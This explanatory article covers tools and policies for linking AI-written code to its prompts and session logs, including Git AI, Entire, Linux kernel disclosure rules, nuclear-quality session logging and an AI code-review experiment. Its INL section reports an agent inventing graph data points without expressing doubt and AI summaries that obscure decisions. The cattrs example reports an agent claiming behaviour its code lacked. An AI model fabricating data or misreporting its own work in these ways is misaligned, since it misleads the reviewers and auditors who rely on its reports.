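Ruth's October fix is in the project's history, but the conversation that explains it is on her laptop. A tool can connect them by copying the conversation into the history or leaving a link there. Git identifies every commit by a hash, a long string that it calculates from the commit's files, its message and the commit before it. If Ruth changes one letter in an old message, that commit and every commit after it get new hashes. Text in the message therefore stays with the commit but is hard to change later, while anything stored outside the commit is easy to change but has to refer to a hash that may disappear.

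### Prompts and tags in the commit message

Varda pasted his prompts into Cloudflare's commit messages by hand. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (spinellis.gr, 2026) proposes a convention in which headers at the end of the message record the prompts, the AI's responses, the amount of text processed and the AI's role. In one example, the recorded response is a single sentence about making a heading's box two pixels larger, although the model produced almost 3,000 tokens (fragments of text). Such a message preserves what people asked for and roughly what they got, but not the commands or test results in between.

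Anyone can read these headers without installing a tool, but they apply to the whole commit, so they don't show which prompt led to which line. If a prompt contains a customer's name, removing the name later means rewriting the history from that commit onwards.

A one-line tag preserves much less. The Apache Software Foundation's *Commit messages for AI-assisted code*, an unofficial draft, recommends a line that begins with "Generated-by:" and names the tool, and the Linux kernel has a similar "Assisted-by" line. These lines show that a tool was involved, but not what anyone asked it to do. Labelled lines at the end of a commit message, called trailers in Git, can also hold a link or an ID that leads to a conversation stored elsewhere.

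### From a line to its prompt with Git AI

Git notes attach text to a commit without changing the commit, so its hash stays the same and someone can add a note years later. Git stores the notes under a ref, a named pointer inside the repository. The open-source extension Git AI uses notes to record which lines came from which session.

Suppose Ruth had installed Git AI before she fixed the booking bug. Just before the agent edits a file, Git AI takes a snapshot and counts any changes since the previous snapshot as human work. Right after the edit, it takes another snapshot and marks the difference as the agent's. Git AI relies on the agent to report its edits and doesn't guess who wrote the code from its style. If Ruth pasted in a function from a chat website, Git AI would count it as hers, because no agent would have reported it.

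When she commits, Git AI combines the snapshots into a note, which for her fix might begin like this:

```
booking.py
  session_1 3,42-45,60-63
```

The numbers are the positions of the import, the new lines in the function, and the test. Below them, Git AI adds the agent, the model, Ruth's name, and the address of the full session.

Two years later, somebody has added twenty lines near the top of the file, and the line that converts the result back to UTC has moved from 45 to 65. A programmer who wants to remove that line runs `git-ai blame` on the file. The command first runs Git's own `blame`, which finds Ruth's commit and the line's original number, 45. It then reads the note on that commit, finds 45 within the range 42–45 and gets the session's ID.

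In *Shipping Message-level Attribution*, Cunniffe, one of Git AI's developers, writes that since version 1.4.0 the tool also links each line to the exact part of the conversation behind it: the user's message, the model's reasoning, the commands and the resulting edit. Line 45 should lead to Ruth's correction about the door locks, which is what the programmer needs to know. Line 43, which looks up the hall's time zone, should lead to her later correction about Lisbon.

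Whether the programmer can read the session depends on where it is stored. According to Git AI's *Using the /ask skill*, individual users' sessions are kept in a database on their own computers, where only they can see them. The programmer would then have a valid ID but couldn't read the conversation, which is on Ruth's old laptop. Companies can instead use a shared store, described in Git AI's *Prompt + Context Store*, which is open to engineers with read access to the repository. It filters out secrets and personal data when sessions arrive, and shows readers either the full session or a generated summary. The `/ask` command lets a person or an agent ask about the code and get an answer based on the stored session.

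This kind of link works only from a line of code that exists. The address check missing from Cloudflare's library has no line to look up. Ruth's refusal to let the agent store local times has no line either, although anyone who opens the full session from another line will find it there.

### Checkpoints in the repository with Entire

Entire, another recording tool, saves the conversation itself in Git. When a developer commits, it stores a checkpoint, which Entire describes as a set of files with the prompts, the transcript and details such as the names of the files the session touched. It then adds a trailer with the checkpoint's ID to the commit message. Entire chose a trailer over Git notes because ordinary pushes skip notes, rebasing changes the commit hashes they depend on, and hosting sites don't support them consistently.

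Entire originally stored all checkpoints on one shared branch, separate from the code. Baumann and colleagues built SWE-chat from these branches in public repositories. A shared branch becomes a bottleneck when many agents update it at once. Entire therefore offered a separate ref for each checkpoint, which also keeps pushes fast as the history grows (*Introducing Ref-Based Checkpoint Storage*, 2026). According to Entire's *Checkpoint storage*, separate refs have been the default since version 0.10.0, but repositories that adopted Entire earlier keep the shared branch until someone switches them.

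The `entire why` command takes a line and returns the commit, checkpoint, prompt and session behind it. But Entire labels each commit as a whole. If the agent wrote the fix and Ruth retyped one line before committing, Git AI would credit that line to her, while Entire would give it the same label as the rest of the commit. Entire considers permanent line-by-line records fragile, because lines move, split and merge, and a tool would have to repair the records wherever the history changes.

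The difference hardly matters for ten lines from one session. But if a commit contains 3,000 lines from four sessions, a programmer using Entire may have to search four transcripts, whereas Git AI can identify a single message.

Entire's checkpoints are harder to keep private. Anyone who can read the repository can read them, including everyone if the repository is public. Entire removes probable secrets before saving, but its filters can miss short passwords and never scan images, so a screenshot of a customer's account would be saved unchanged. The filter for personal data is off by default. An optional language model can also check for names and addresses, but it works only with the old shared branch, not the current default. Entire calls redaction "a safety net rather than a guarantee". A team can reduce the risk by keeping checkpoints on its own computers or pushing them to a separate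 repository with fewer readers.

### Markdown files

Tools such as SpecStory save conversations as Markdown, a simple text format, in the project's folder. Ruth can then commit the file together with her fix. To get from a line of code to the conversation, a programmer runs `git blame`, opens the commit and checks whether it includes a conversation file. This lookup needs no special software, but it works only if developers commit each conversation with the right code.

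One Hacker News commenter described a team that commits its specifications and prompts. This seemed fine at first, but over time the team accumulated hundreds or thousands of files, with duplication and small inconsistencies, and found it hard to search them for a particular section. Another commenter complained about agents finding old requirements and building from them. Conversation files in the project's folder increase that risk because an agent's ordinary searches cover them, whereas notes and checkpoint refs don't appear among the project's files.

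### Logs on the hosting platform

When Copilot's agent runs on GitHub's servers, GitHub keeps the session log and shows it on the repository's Agents tab. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) introduced a commit-message trailer that links each of the agent's commits to its session log. Each commit also names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author.

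The link works only as long as GitHub keeps the log and the reader has access to it, although GitHub describes the link as permanent. A few logs may already be missing or may never have existed. Richards and colleagues report the average number of tool calls for runs with a non-empty log, and their totals imply that about 11,000 of the 635,886 runs, just under 2%, had an empty or missing log.

Everyone with access to the repository can read these logs. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* says users can archive them but not delete them, which is a serious drawback if someone pastes a password or a customer's details into a prompt. Copilot sessions on a developer's own computer are private unless the developer shares them, and the developer can delete them.

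Companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts can export their own copies of prompts, responses and tool calls, either as a continuous stream or on request (GitHub, *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*, 2026). The export covers cloud agents, the command line and several code editors. A company that sets it up can still read its old conversations if it leaves GitHub, but it will need its own way to match them to commits.

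### What happens when the history changes?

Programmers often tidy up their commits before or during a merge. Suppose Ruth's branch has three commits and Piet merges it with GitHub's "Squash and merge" button. GitHub's *Pull request merges* explains that the three become a single commit on the main branch, with a default message that Piet can edit. A Markdown file survives because it is part of the project, but prompts and trailers survive only if they end up in the new message. Some hosts drop trailers during the merge, and Entire's *Run a checkpoint health check* advises GitLab users to set up a message template that includes the original messages.

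Notes stay attached to the three old commits, which are no longer part of the main branch's history. Git AI can combine these notes into one on the new commit, and it does so automatically on Ruth's computer. But Piet's merge runs on GitHub's servers, where her copy of Git AI isn't installed, so the team has to add Git AI's automated job to the repository or use the version for teams. This requirement is easy to overlook because everything works during a trial on one laptop, and the links disappear only when people start merging through the website.

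Rebasing moves a branch's commits onto a newer version of the main branch. It recreates each commit with the same message but normally a new hash, so trailers are kept but notes stay attached to the old commits. Git can copy notes to the new commits, but only if the user has set `notes.rewriteRef`, which has no default value, according to Git's *notes.adoc*. Git AI doesn't depend on that option. It goes through the new commits in order and matches their lines to the original sessions, including lines that someone adjusted while resolving a conflict. GitHub's "Rebase and merge" button always creates new hashes, so it requires the same extra setup as a squash on the website.

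Git AI loses track of files renamed with `git mv`, and it doesn't support programs such as `git filter-repo` that rewrite a repository's history in bulk. Teams use these programs to remove leaked passwords, so a team that cleans up one leak could lose the links between thousands of unrelated lines and the conversations that produced them.

If Ruth's company moves to another host, the records it keeps will depend on how it copies the repository. An ordinary clone fetches branches and tags, so it includes commit messages, Markdown files and Entire's old shared branch, but not notes or Entire's newer refs. A mirror clone copies every ref, including those. Neither copies the logs on GitHub's Agents tab, so the commit trailers that link to those logs would still point to the old host after the move.

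Later edits by hand can hide the link between code and its conversation. If a colleague renames the variable `local` to `wall_time`, `git blame` credits the changed lines to the colleague's commit. Git AI and Entire both start from `blame`, so their search ends at that commit, which has no conversation about daylight saving time. The old link still exists, but the programmer has to look at the version before the rename to find it. A code comment about the door locks would still be there after the rename, so it is worth writing one even if the team saves every session.

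### Is there a common format?

Each tool records its links differently, so a team that switches agents may end up with several kinds of record. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), published in January by the company behind the Cursor code editor, proposes a standard for these records. An Agent Trace record can include a commit, a file, a range of lines, the model and the address of the conversation, and it labels the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. To look up a line, a tool uses `blame` to find the commit, as Git AI does, and then searches that commit's record for the line. A record can also include a hash of the lines, so that a tool can recognise them after someone moves them unchanged to another file.

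The proposal leaves the hardest questions open, such as where to store the records and what to do with them after a rebase. A record needs neither a commit nor the address of a conversation, so a tool can follow the standard without giving anyone a way to find the prompts. The specification's formal rules allow only two-part version numbers such as 0.1, but all its complete examples use 0.1.0. In late November, ten months after publication, it was still a request for comments at that version.

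In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reported early support for Agent Trace from the coding agents Cline and OpenCode, and from Git AI. Thoughtworks placed it in its "Assess" category and advised teams using coding agents to evaluate tools that implement it.

Git AI presents its own notes format as the open standard, and at least one other program, TraceVault, has code to read those notes (in *gitai.rs*). *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) proposes a third format, which combines a record of who wrote which code with a replayable record of the conversation. GitHub and Entire each link their sessions with their own trailers. No format is common enough yet for a team to assume that its next tool will read its old records, so the team should check that it can export the conversations as plain text.

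### How much space do the logs need?

Storage is cheap enough that its cost needn't determine how a company keeps its logs. The log entries in AgentLogs take up 63.0 GB compressed for 635,886 runs, or about 99 KB per run. A company with 1,000 runs a day would add about 36 GB a year. At a typical cloud storage price of two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping a full year's logs would cost less than a dollar a month.

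Sessions on developers' own computers may be larger. One run in AgentLogs corresponds roughly to one prompt in other datasets, and SWE-chat sessions average about 13 prompts, so a session would be about 1.3 MB. If each pull request came from one session, the illustrative team with 30 pull requests a day would produce almost 10 GB in 250 working days. AgentLogs also compresses many similar logs together, so separate files would probably need more space.

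The amount of log data would be manageable even for Anthropic, which merged more than 30,000 changes on its busiest day in September. If each change had taken 1.7 runs of average size, as a task in AgentLogs does, that day's logs would total about 5 GB. A year at that rate would produce 1.8 TB.

Those amounts are more of a problem in a Git repository than in ordinary cloud storage, because every clone that includes the checkpoints downloads all of them. Entire's newer refs help because an ordinary clone leaves them out. Git AI's notes contain only line numbers and a few details about each session. If the notes took 1 KB per commit, 1,000 commits a day would add less than 0.4 GB a year.

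### Comparing the methods

Keeping conversations in Git makes them harder to restrict and delete, but it also makes a team less dependent on a vendor. Git AI is meant to work with every company's agents, yet its website has a page headed "Git AI is now part of OpenAI". If the product changed or disappeared, its notes would still be readable with plain Git, but conversations in its hosted store might not be.

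The independent comparison in con/serve's *Git AI* suggests using Git AI for line-by-line records and Entire or a similar program for the reasoning. That makes sense for a team that often has to trace individual lines. Most teams probably need only the reason in the commit message or a comment, and a trailer that points to a conversation stored outside the code repository.

| Method | Line-level detail | After a squash or rebase | Who can read the conversation | Deleting one conversation | Dependence on a vendor |
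|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the commit message | No, whole commit | Survives a rebase; a squash can drop it | Everyone with repository access | Requires rewriting history | None |
| One-line tag | No | Same as above | No conversation stored | Nothing to delete | None |
| Git notes without a special tool | Only if someone adds it | Lost unless the team configures Git | Everyone with repository access | Easy to remove, but old versions remain in the notes' history | None |
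| Git AI | Yes | Survives; merges on a website need extra setup | The developer alone, or engineers admitted to the team's store | Possible without changing the code's history | Low for notes, higher for a hosted store |
| Entire | No, whole commit | Survives a rebase; a squash can drop the link | Everyone with access to the repository that holds the checkpoints | Remove its ref; harder on the old shared branch | Low, since plain Git can read the files |
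| Markdown files | No, whole commit | Survives | Everyone with repository access | Old commits keep a copy | None once saved |
| GitHub's Agents tab | No, whole commit | Survives a rebase; a squash can drop the link | Everyone with repository access | Impossible for cloud sessions | High, unless the company exports its logs |

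## Who already asks for prompts or session logs?

Cloudflare published Varda's prompts voluntarily. The Linux kernel project asks contributors for their prompts, although its developers have argued for much of 2026 about whether a commit should disclose any use of AI.

### What the Linux kernel asks for

Under the Linux kernel's guidelines for tool-generated content, contributors should be open about where the content came from. They can list the tools, the parts of the patch those tools affected, the testing, and the prompts. If most of the code came from a single prompt or a short series, contributors should include the prompts themselves. After a longer session, they should summarise the prompts and the help they received. The guidelines apply when a tool wrote a meaningful part of a patch or its description, but they don't cover spelling corrections, completed variable names or reformatting.

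Ruth's October fix took three prompts, so she would include them all, and a reviewer would read about the door locks in her own words. A session of 13 prompts, the average in SWE-chat, would probably need only a summary. The guidelines don't say how many prompts count as short, and they don't ask for the session log.

The guidelines let each maintainer decide how to handle such a patch. Maintainers may treat it like any other, ask for extra testing, review it after human-written patches or reject it outright. They may also suggest a better prompt instead of specific code changes, which is much easier if they can see the original prompt.

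Earlier drafts of the guidelines would have put prompts in the permanent Git history. In July 2025, Gilbert (2025), in *[RFC PATCH] docs*, proposed including them in the commit message where possible, so that others could learn techniques that work. That October, Hansen, in *[PATCH] Documentation*, posted a draft from the kernel's technical advisory board that still placed short prompts "in the commit log". The current guidelines don't contain those words, so a contributor can put the prompts in the cover letter instead. The mailing list's archive keeps that letter, but it doesn't normally become part of the Git history, so a programmer who later runs `git blame` would have to find the email to see the prompts.

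The Linux kernel has separate rules for AI tools. Its *AI Coding Assistants* document forbids agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Only a person can legally certify this. Whoever signs must first review all the AI-generated code and takes full responsibility for it. A later version also tells agents that fix bugs to state explicitly what they could not build or test, and never to send anything themselves.

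### Why the kernel shortened its AI tag

The same document asks for an "Assisted-by" tag in the commit message. Its format has become less and less detailed:

| Stage | Example of the tag |
|---|---|
| Linux 7.0 | `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse` |
| Development version, August 2026 | `Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse` |
| Proposal of October 2026 | No tag required |

Coccinelle and sparse are conventional code analysis tools, and naming them is optional. The important change is that "LLM" (large language model) replaces the names of the particular agent and model. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, who proposed the change, complained that the kernel's history had begun to serve as free advertising for AI companies, and he couldn't see what anyone gained from the details. Theodore Ts'o, quoted on the mailing list by Chehab (2026), added that some developers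 use unreleased models whose names may be secret.

With the shorter tag, developers can't search for one tool's work, because a search for "LLM" returns the work of every model. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) summarises the first round of this debate. Two developers had argued that naming the tool would help if it turned out to produce a particular kind of bug, because other developers could then find everything it had written.

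Several developers thought it more important to know how a contributor had used AI than which model they had used. Konstantin Ryabitsev, replying to Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, had instructed his agent to write `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. That is more useful to a reviewer than the name of a model, and hardly any longer. The development version doesn't require this detail.

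### Should a commit show that AI helped?

Brauner would have preferred to end disclosure altogether. Jeff Layton proposed that in July 2026, because many contributors ignored the rule, the tags advertised proprietary products and nobody had explained what the information was for. In the exchange that Stoakes (2026) quoted and joined, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, replied that he wanted to know when to review a patch as AI-assisted work. Laurent Pinchart used the information to decide how to review a patch and what priority to give it.

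In 2025, the maintainer Steven Rostedt learned from a news article that AI had written an entire patch he had received. He told the mailing list that if he had known, he would have examined it more thoroughly and found a very minor mistake. This is one reviewer's judgement in hindsight, but the benefit of disclosure he describes is plausible.

Rostedt would have needed the information only while reviewing the patch, so a cover letter would have been enough. Layton suggested the cover letter because it has room to explain how the contributor used the AI. Stoakes preferred a standard tag, which people can spot and search for immediately. A permanent tag also has other uses, such as tracking down code if a copyright problem emerges.

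Developers also disagreed about how much help requires a tag. Burkov (2026) listed seven levels, from having a model write the whole patch to learning something from the AI summary above Google search results. He used the tag when a model wrote the code, whether or not he had checked every line. He left it out when he used a model to explore designs, find a bug or review his own patch, because tagging those uses would make almost every patch count as AI-assisted. Even if all contributors followed a tagging rule in good faith, they could apply it differently, which would make the tags hard to interpret.

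Compliance was poor. About 10% of the 18,533 commits in the release candidates of Linux 7.3 had the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), but developers believed AI use was much more common. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, thought one of the main reasons was that contributors didn't know about the rule. When he asked contributors about their work, they tended to apologise and add the tags from then on. At least one maintainer was also removing the tags from patches before accepting them.

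A reviewer can still learn something about a patch from its tag, but at these rates can infer almost nothing from a missing one. The rule may also discourage honesty, because maintainers can delay or reject a patch over how it was made, which gives contributors who expect extra scrutiny a reason to stay silent.

In October, the developer Sasha Levin proposed removing the tag requirement, and this time Kroah-Hartman agreed. Pinchart argued that clear expectations are necessary even if some people ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that the kernel project would not make rules against using particular tools, although the tag had never prohibited any. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported the removal as decided, but Linuxiac noted a day later that maintainers had not yet merged the change.

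LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, warns that without the tags nobody will be able to tell which parts of Linux came from AI. US copyright law doesn't protect purely AI-generated material, so companies might be able to ignore the kernel's licence. But the tags would have helped little in such a dispute, because they don't identify the lines that AI wrote, and most AI-assisted commits probably never had a tag.

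Levin's proposal leaves the guidelines on prompts unchanged. According to the LWN report that LPAR quotes, maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but they want that information in the cover letter. If the change goes through, the kernel's guidelines will still call for short prompts, but its permanent history may not show that AI was involved.

### What other projects require

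Most popular projects have no written policy on AI. Hora and Robbes looked for policies in the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars and found them in 118, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Of these policies, 78% permit contributions made with AI, 74% require human involvement and 51% (about 60 projects) require contributors to disclose their use of AI. A later analysis of 281 policies also found that most allow some AI use, often on condition that a person takes part, takes responsibility and discloses the AI use.

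None of these percentages measures how many projects ask for prompts. A one-line tag like the Apache Software Foundation's counts as disclosure, but Piet would learn nothing about the door locks from it.

The reasons projects give for their policies help explain why many ask for so little. In another study that Rahman and colleagues cite, those reasons included saving maintainers' time, holding contributors accountable, limiting legal risk and preserving ways for newcomers to learn. A project can pursue most of these aims by requiring that a person understand the change and answer questions about it. Asking for prompts could even take up more of maintainers' time, because somebody has to read them.

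Written policies may still change what people disclose. Chen and colleagues, also cited there, found that projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion during review. The policies may not be the cause, since these projects may already have had more attentive maintainers.

### What reviewers want to see

Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers directly what makes an AI-written pull request worth their time. Their survey covered 239 practitioners from 31 countries, all with experience of code review and with varying exposure to such pull requests. AI authorship alone was not a reason for rejection. Respondents were more willing to review a change that had these qualities:

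- a limited scope;
- a reason based on the needs of the project;
- evidence that it works, beyond passing the automated checks;
- a contributor who responds to questions;
- someone who will look after the code once it is merged.

Prompts and session logs are missing from both this list and the paper's summary of the safeguards respondents proposed, which include limits on AI use, evidence suited to the risk, and rules that send a change to the right owner. Some respondents may still have wanted to see prompts, but prompts are not among the main demands.

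For the online cancellation feature, for example, Ruth could limit her pull request to cancellations and explain that the city checks them every January. She could report that she cancelled a test booking and the hall door stayed locked, then answer Piet's questions and agree to fix later faults. Piet would have everything on the list without opening the conversation. If she pasted the whole session log without an explanation, he would have to find the city's checks himself, and he still wouldn't know whether she had tried the door.

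Rahman and colleagues call the missing reasons, testing and ownership "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to supply whatever the contributor leaves out. When judging newcomers, respondents cared more about whether the person took part in the current review than about the reputation shown on their profile. A prompt can supply a missing reason without showing that the contributor will stay involved.

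These answers describe what reviewers say they value, but reviewers with forty pull requests waiting may reject a long explanation as quickly as a long log. Few of them may ever have had prompts to look at, and people seldom ask for something they haven't tried.

### Session logs under nuclear quality rules

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory went much further in May 2026 by putting complete session logs in their project's repository. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes how they used agents to extend TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium moves through materials. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that most fusion power plant designs need as fuel. TMAP8 follows NQA-1, a quality standard for the American nuclear industry, although fusion software doesn't have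 to.

The agents built two validation cases, which compare the program's results with published measurements. One agent, Claude Code, implemented a model from a paper on tritium in a lithium ceramic. The other, Codex, had no published model to follow, so it had to help develop one for deuterium, another form of hydrogen, in tungsten with a thin oxide layer.

Bhave and colleagues count the developer who directs the agent as the author, however much of the code the agent writes. NQA-1 requires someone other than the originator to verify the software, so if the agent counted as the originator, the developer who prompted it could verify the result alone. Treating the developer as the author means that a second person has to verify it. The laboratory's own quality plan requires the verifier to be human and allows AI reviewers only to help improve the work beforehand. Agarwal and colleagues' review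 statistics also depend on whether the developer or the agent counts as the author.

An error in the ceramic case shows why the standard requires someone to check. The published paper was ambiguous about an equation term that describes how tritium escapes as damaged material heals. The agent left the term out, so the program overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. Human review and extensive testing revealed the mistake, which automated checks alone had missed. In the tungsten case, the agent had to read measurements off a graph and invented some of the points without expressing any doubt, so the researchers did that work by hand.

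The framework links each session to a written reason for the work. Before starting, the agent asks for the number of an issue that describes the purpose, design and expected effect of the change. The commits refer to that issue and record how much AI contributed, and the session log goes into the repository. An auditor can therefore trace a line of code to its commit, read the issue to learn why someone wanted the change, and check the log to see how the agent made it. The tungsten case produced about 70 commits, some by people alone, and its pull request links to the session files.

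The agents sometimes overlooked instructions in the project's AGENTS.md file during long sessions, so Bhave and colleagues recommend having Git run a script that copies the log before each commit.

Raw logs are hard to read, so the framework also requires a human-readable summary. When AI wrote these summaries, they "abbreviated or obscured" how the agent had made its decisions. For Ruth's booking fix, such a summary might say that the agent converted the times inside the function but omit that it had first begun to rewrite the database. The paper recommends instructing agents to preserve important decisions and prompts. Its observation comes from two cases and is not a measured error rate. The Linux kernel guidelines permit contributors to have an agent summarise a long session, so maintainers may receive summaries with the same gaps.

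NQA-1, which dates from a time when people wrote the code, requires traceability, documentation and independent verification. Bhave and colleagues store session logs to meet those requirements when they use agents. Another team could argue that a detailed issue, a good commit message and a record of the review are enough.

### Do any laws require prompts?

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically while they operate. Companies that provide or use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Ordinary programming is not on the list, so the Act doesn't require Ruth's company to keep her conversations with an agent.

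If the company used the same agent to build a program that ranks job applicants, the finished program would have to log its own operation. The company would also need technical documentation of how it developed the program, including any third-party tools it used. That documentation might have to describe the coding agent's role, but the company wouldn't have to keep the prompts.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices sold in the EU, and its main obligations apply from December 2027. Manufacturers must document a product's design and development, assess its security risks, list its components and keep test reports. They must keep these records for at least ten years. The Act doesn't mention prompts, and a manufacturer can comply with these requirements without keeping them. A saved conversation with the agent might still be useful evidence if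 a regulator asked why the developers chose a particular protection.

Courts can demand conversations that a company already has. In American federal lawsuits, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side request relevant electronic information that the other side holds, including session logs on a laptop. If an American sports club sued Ruth's company because the club's cancellation records had disappeared, the session in which Ruth told the agent to keep cancelled bookings would be relevant, and the club could request it. The company could object that the request was disproportionate or that the conversation was legally privileged.

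Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to preserve the relevant information it has, but it doesn't have to record every session in case someone sues. Ruth's company would have to stop Claude Code from deleting the relevant logs after 30 days. Under Rule 37(e), a court can impose penalties if a company fails to take reasonable steps to preserve the information and it is lost for good. If the company destroyed it on purpose, the court can tell the jury to assume that it was unfavourable to the company.

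European courts generally order less disclosure, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive expands it for some claims about software. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who makes a plausible claim that a defective product injured them, or damaged their property or private data, can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. That evidence could include coding conversations, but the directive doesn't require companies to keep them.

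## Does reading the conversation help a reviewer find more problems?

If Ruth attached her conversation to the pull request, Piet would learn about the door locks without having to ask, but he wouldn't necessarily find more faults in her code. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading the conversation helps reviewers find faults, in a November experiment that used only AI reviewers. Some saw only the finished change and the project around it, while others could also read the session log of the agent that wrote the change, or an extract from it.

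### A claim about hooks

One of the changes was to cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. It can turn `{"x": "1"}` into an object of type `Inner` whose field `x` is the number 1. Developers who want a different conversion for a type can register a hook, a function that cattrs calls whenever it builds an object of that type.

The task was to make cattrs keep the valid fields when others can't be converted, and report the errors. The coding agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, decided to write a second conversion path beside the existing one. It wrote in a message during the session that the new path would still use the registered hooks, so custom conversions would keep working.

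An AI reviewer read that message and tested the claim. It registered a hook that ignores its input and always returns `Inner(999)`, then ran both conversions. In simplified form:

```
converter.register_structure_hook(Inner, lambda value, _: Inner(999))

converter.structure({"x": "1"}, Inner)                # Inner(999)
converter.partial_structure({"x": "1"}, Inner).value  # Inner(1)
```

999 can appear only if cattrs calls the hook. The old method returned 999 and the new one didn't, so the new method bypassed the hook. An ordinary test might have missed this, because 1 looks like the right answer for an input of "1". A reviewer who knew cattrs well might have thought of hooks from the diff alone. The agent's message pointed the reviewer to hooks, but only the test showed that the code was wrong.

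In another case, the reviewer found a useful lead in the test output. FastAPI, a framework for web services, lets developers group addresses into routers and put one router inside another. The agent had to add a setting for automatic replies to one kind of request. The setting can be on, off or unset, and an unset inner router should inherit the outer router's value. The log showed that a test of which setting takes priority had failed, and that all 11 tests in that group passed after a repair. The reviewer then tried deeper nesting, with the setting unset on two levels and turned on only at the outermost. The application rejected the request because the code had recorded "unset" as "off" when it first copied the routes. An extract without command output would have omitted the failed test unless the agent had mentioned it.

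### How the experiment counted problems

Three coding models each attempted the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, a benchmark built from 91 public projects. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked in Codex, and Gemini 3.8 Flash worked in GitHub's Copilot. This produced 339 implementations, each with its session log. The reviewer was always GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in both Codex and Copilot, so there were six combinations of coding model and review tool.

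Luo and colleagues needed a list of known problems to measure the reviewers' findings against. They looked at public projects that record their sessions with Entire, including those in SWE-chat, but found few human review comments. So they had GPT-5.6 Sol compare each implementation with the benchmark's own solution, which the reviewers never saw, and comment on the problems the comparison suggested. This produced 882 reference comments.

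Recall is the share of those comments that a reviewer's own comments matched:

```
         C1 + C2 + ... + C113
recall = --------------------
         G1 + G2 + ... + G113
```

G1 is the number of reference comments on the first task, and C1 is the number of those that the reviewer matched. Adding up the comments before dividing gives each comment the same weight, so a task with ten comments counts ten times as much as a task with one. For example, reviewers working in Codex from the diff alone matched 99 of the 355 comments on GPT-5.5's code, a recall of 27.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged the matches, counting two comments as a match if fixing the problem in one would largely solve the problem in the other.

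Luo and colleagues used 100 human-written pull requests to check their method of writing reference comments. The model compared the first version of the code with the merged version, and its comments covered 81% of the 126 comments human reviewers had made. That was an easier task than the main experiment, because the merged version often included changes made in response to those reviewers. In the main experiment, the model compared two independent solutions, and some of the differences may be matters of taste. Only 51 of the 882 comments explain why an implementation failed the benchmark's tests. The recall figures are therefore a poor guide to how many real bugs AI reviewers miss. They are better for comparing reviewers, because all the reviewers of an implementation were measured against the same list.

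### Higher recall, mostly on two models' code

The table compares reviewers who had only the diff with reviewers who also had the full log, the conversation alone, or an evidence-linked map. The map is a list of facts and questions that an AI system writes from the log before it looks at the code. Each question is linked to a log entry and a place in the code, and includes a case that might fail and a way to test it.

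| Code written by | Review tool | Diff only | Full log | Conversation | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 27.89% | 31.55% | 36.06% | 36.34% |
| GPT-5.5 | Copilot | 26.76% | 33.52% | 37.46% | 38.31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Codex | 26.90% | 28.95% | 30.41% | 36.26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Copilot | 23.68% | 29.82% | 31.87% | 33.92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 16.22% | 15.14% | 16.76% | 18.92% |
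| GPT-5.6 Sol | Copilot | 16.76% | 16.22% | 21.62% | 18.38% |
| Average | | 23.03% | 25.87% | 29.03% | 30.35% |

On average, the full log helped least. Reviewers could choose which parts of it to open, and they read only about a tenth of the text. Reviewers who were given only the conversation had much less to search and did better in all six combinations. Leaving out the command output probably made the agent's plans and assumptions easier to find.

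The full log probably made no difference to recall on GPT-5.6 Sol's code. Recall was lower with the full log, but only by two of the 185 reference comments in Codex and one in Copilot.

The map's lead over the conversation is also uncertain. Luo and colleagues ran each method three times on one combination, GPT-5.5's code reviewed in Copilot. The map and the conversation tied at an average of 36.7%, compared with 34.7% for the full log and 27.1% for the diff alone. The benefit of having some form of the record was stable across these runs.

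The benefit was much smaller on GPT-5.6 Sol's code. With the conversation, reviewers found one more reference comment in Codex and nine more in Copilot, compared with 29 and 38 more on GPT-5.5's code, which had almost twice as many reference comments. One possible reason is that the reviewer was the same model as the author and tended to miss the same problems, so reading the author's assumptions helped it little. Another is that the remaining problems were harder to find, with or without the conversation. Testing a different reviewer model could help separate these explanations. If the second explanation is right, the conversation will become less useful to AI reviewers as coding agents improve.

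On the 51 comments that explain failed tests, average recall rose from 22.90% with the diff alone to 30.81% with the conversation and 40.40% with the map. This is the strongest result in the map's favour, because these are the problems a team would most want to catch. But each coding model had only about 17 such comments, so finding one more or one fewer changes recall in a typical combination by about six percentage points.

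The map reviewers also did more work than the diff-only reviewers. They processed about three to six times as much text, and they made a separate pass through the code in addition to following up the questions in the map. Some of their additional findings may come from this extra work rather than from the log. Comparing the diff-only reviewers with those who read the conversation is fairer, because their reviews took similar amounts of time and money.

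### The conversation or just the request?

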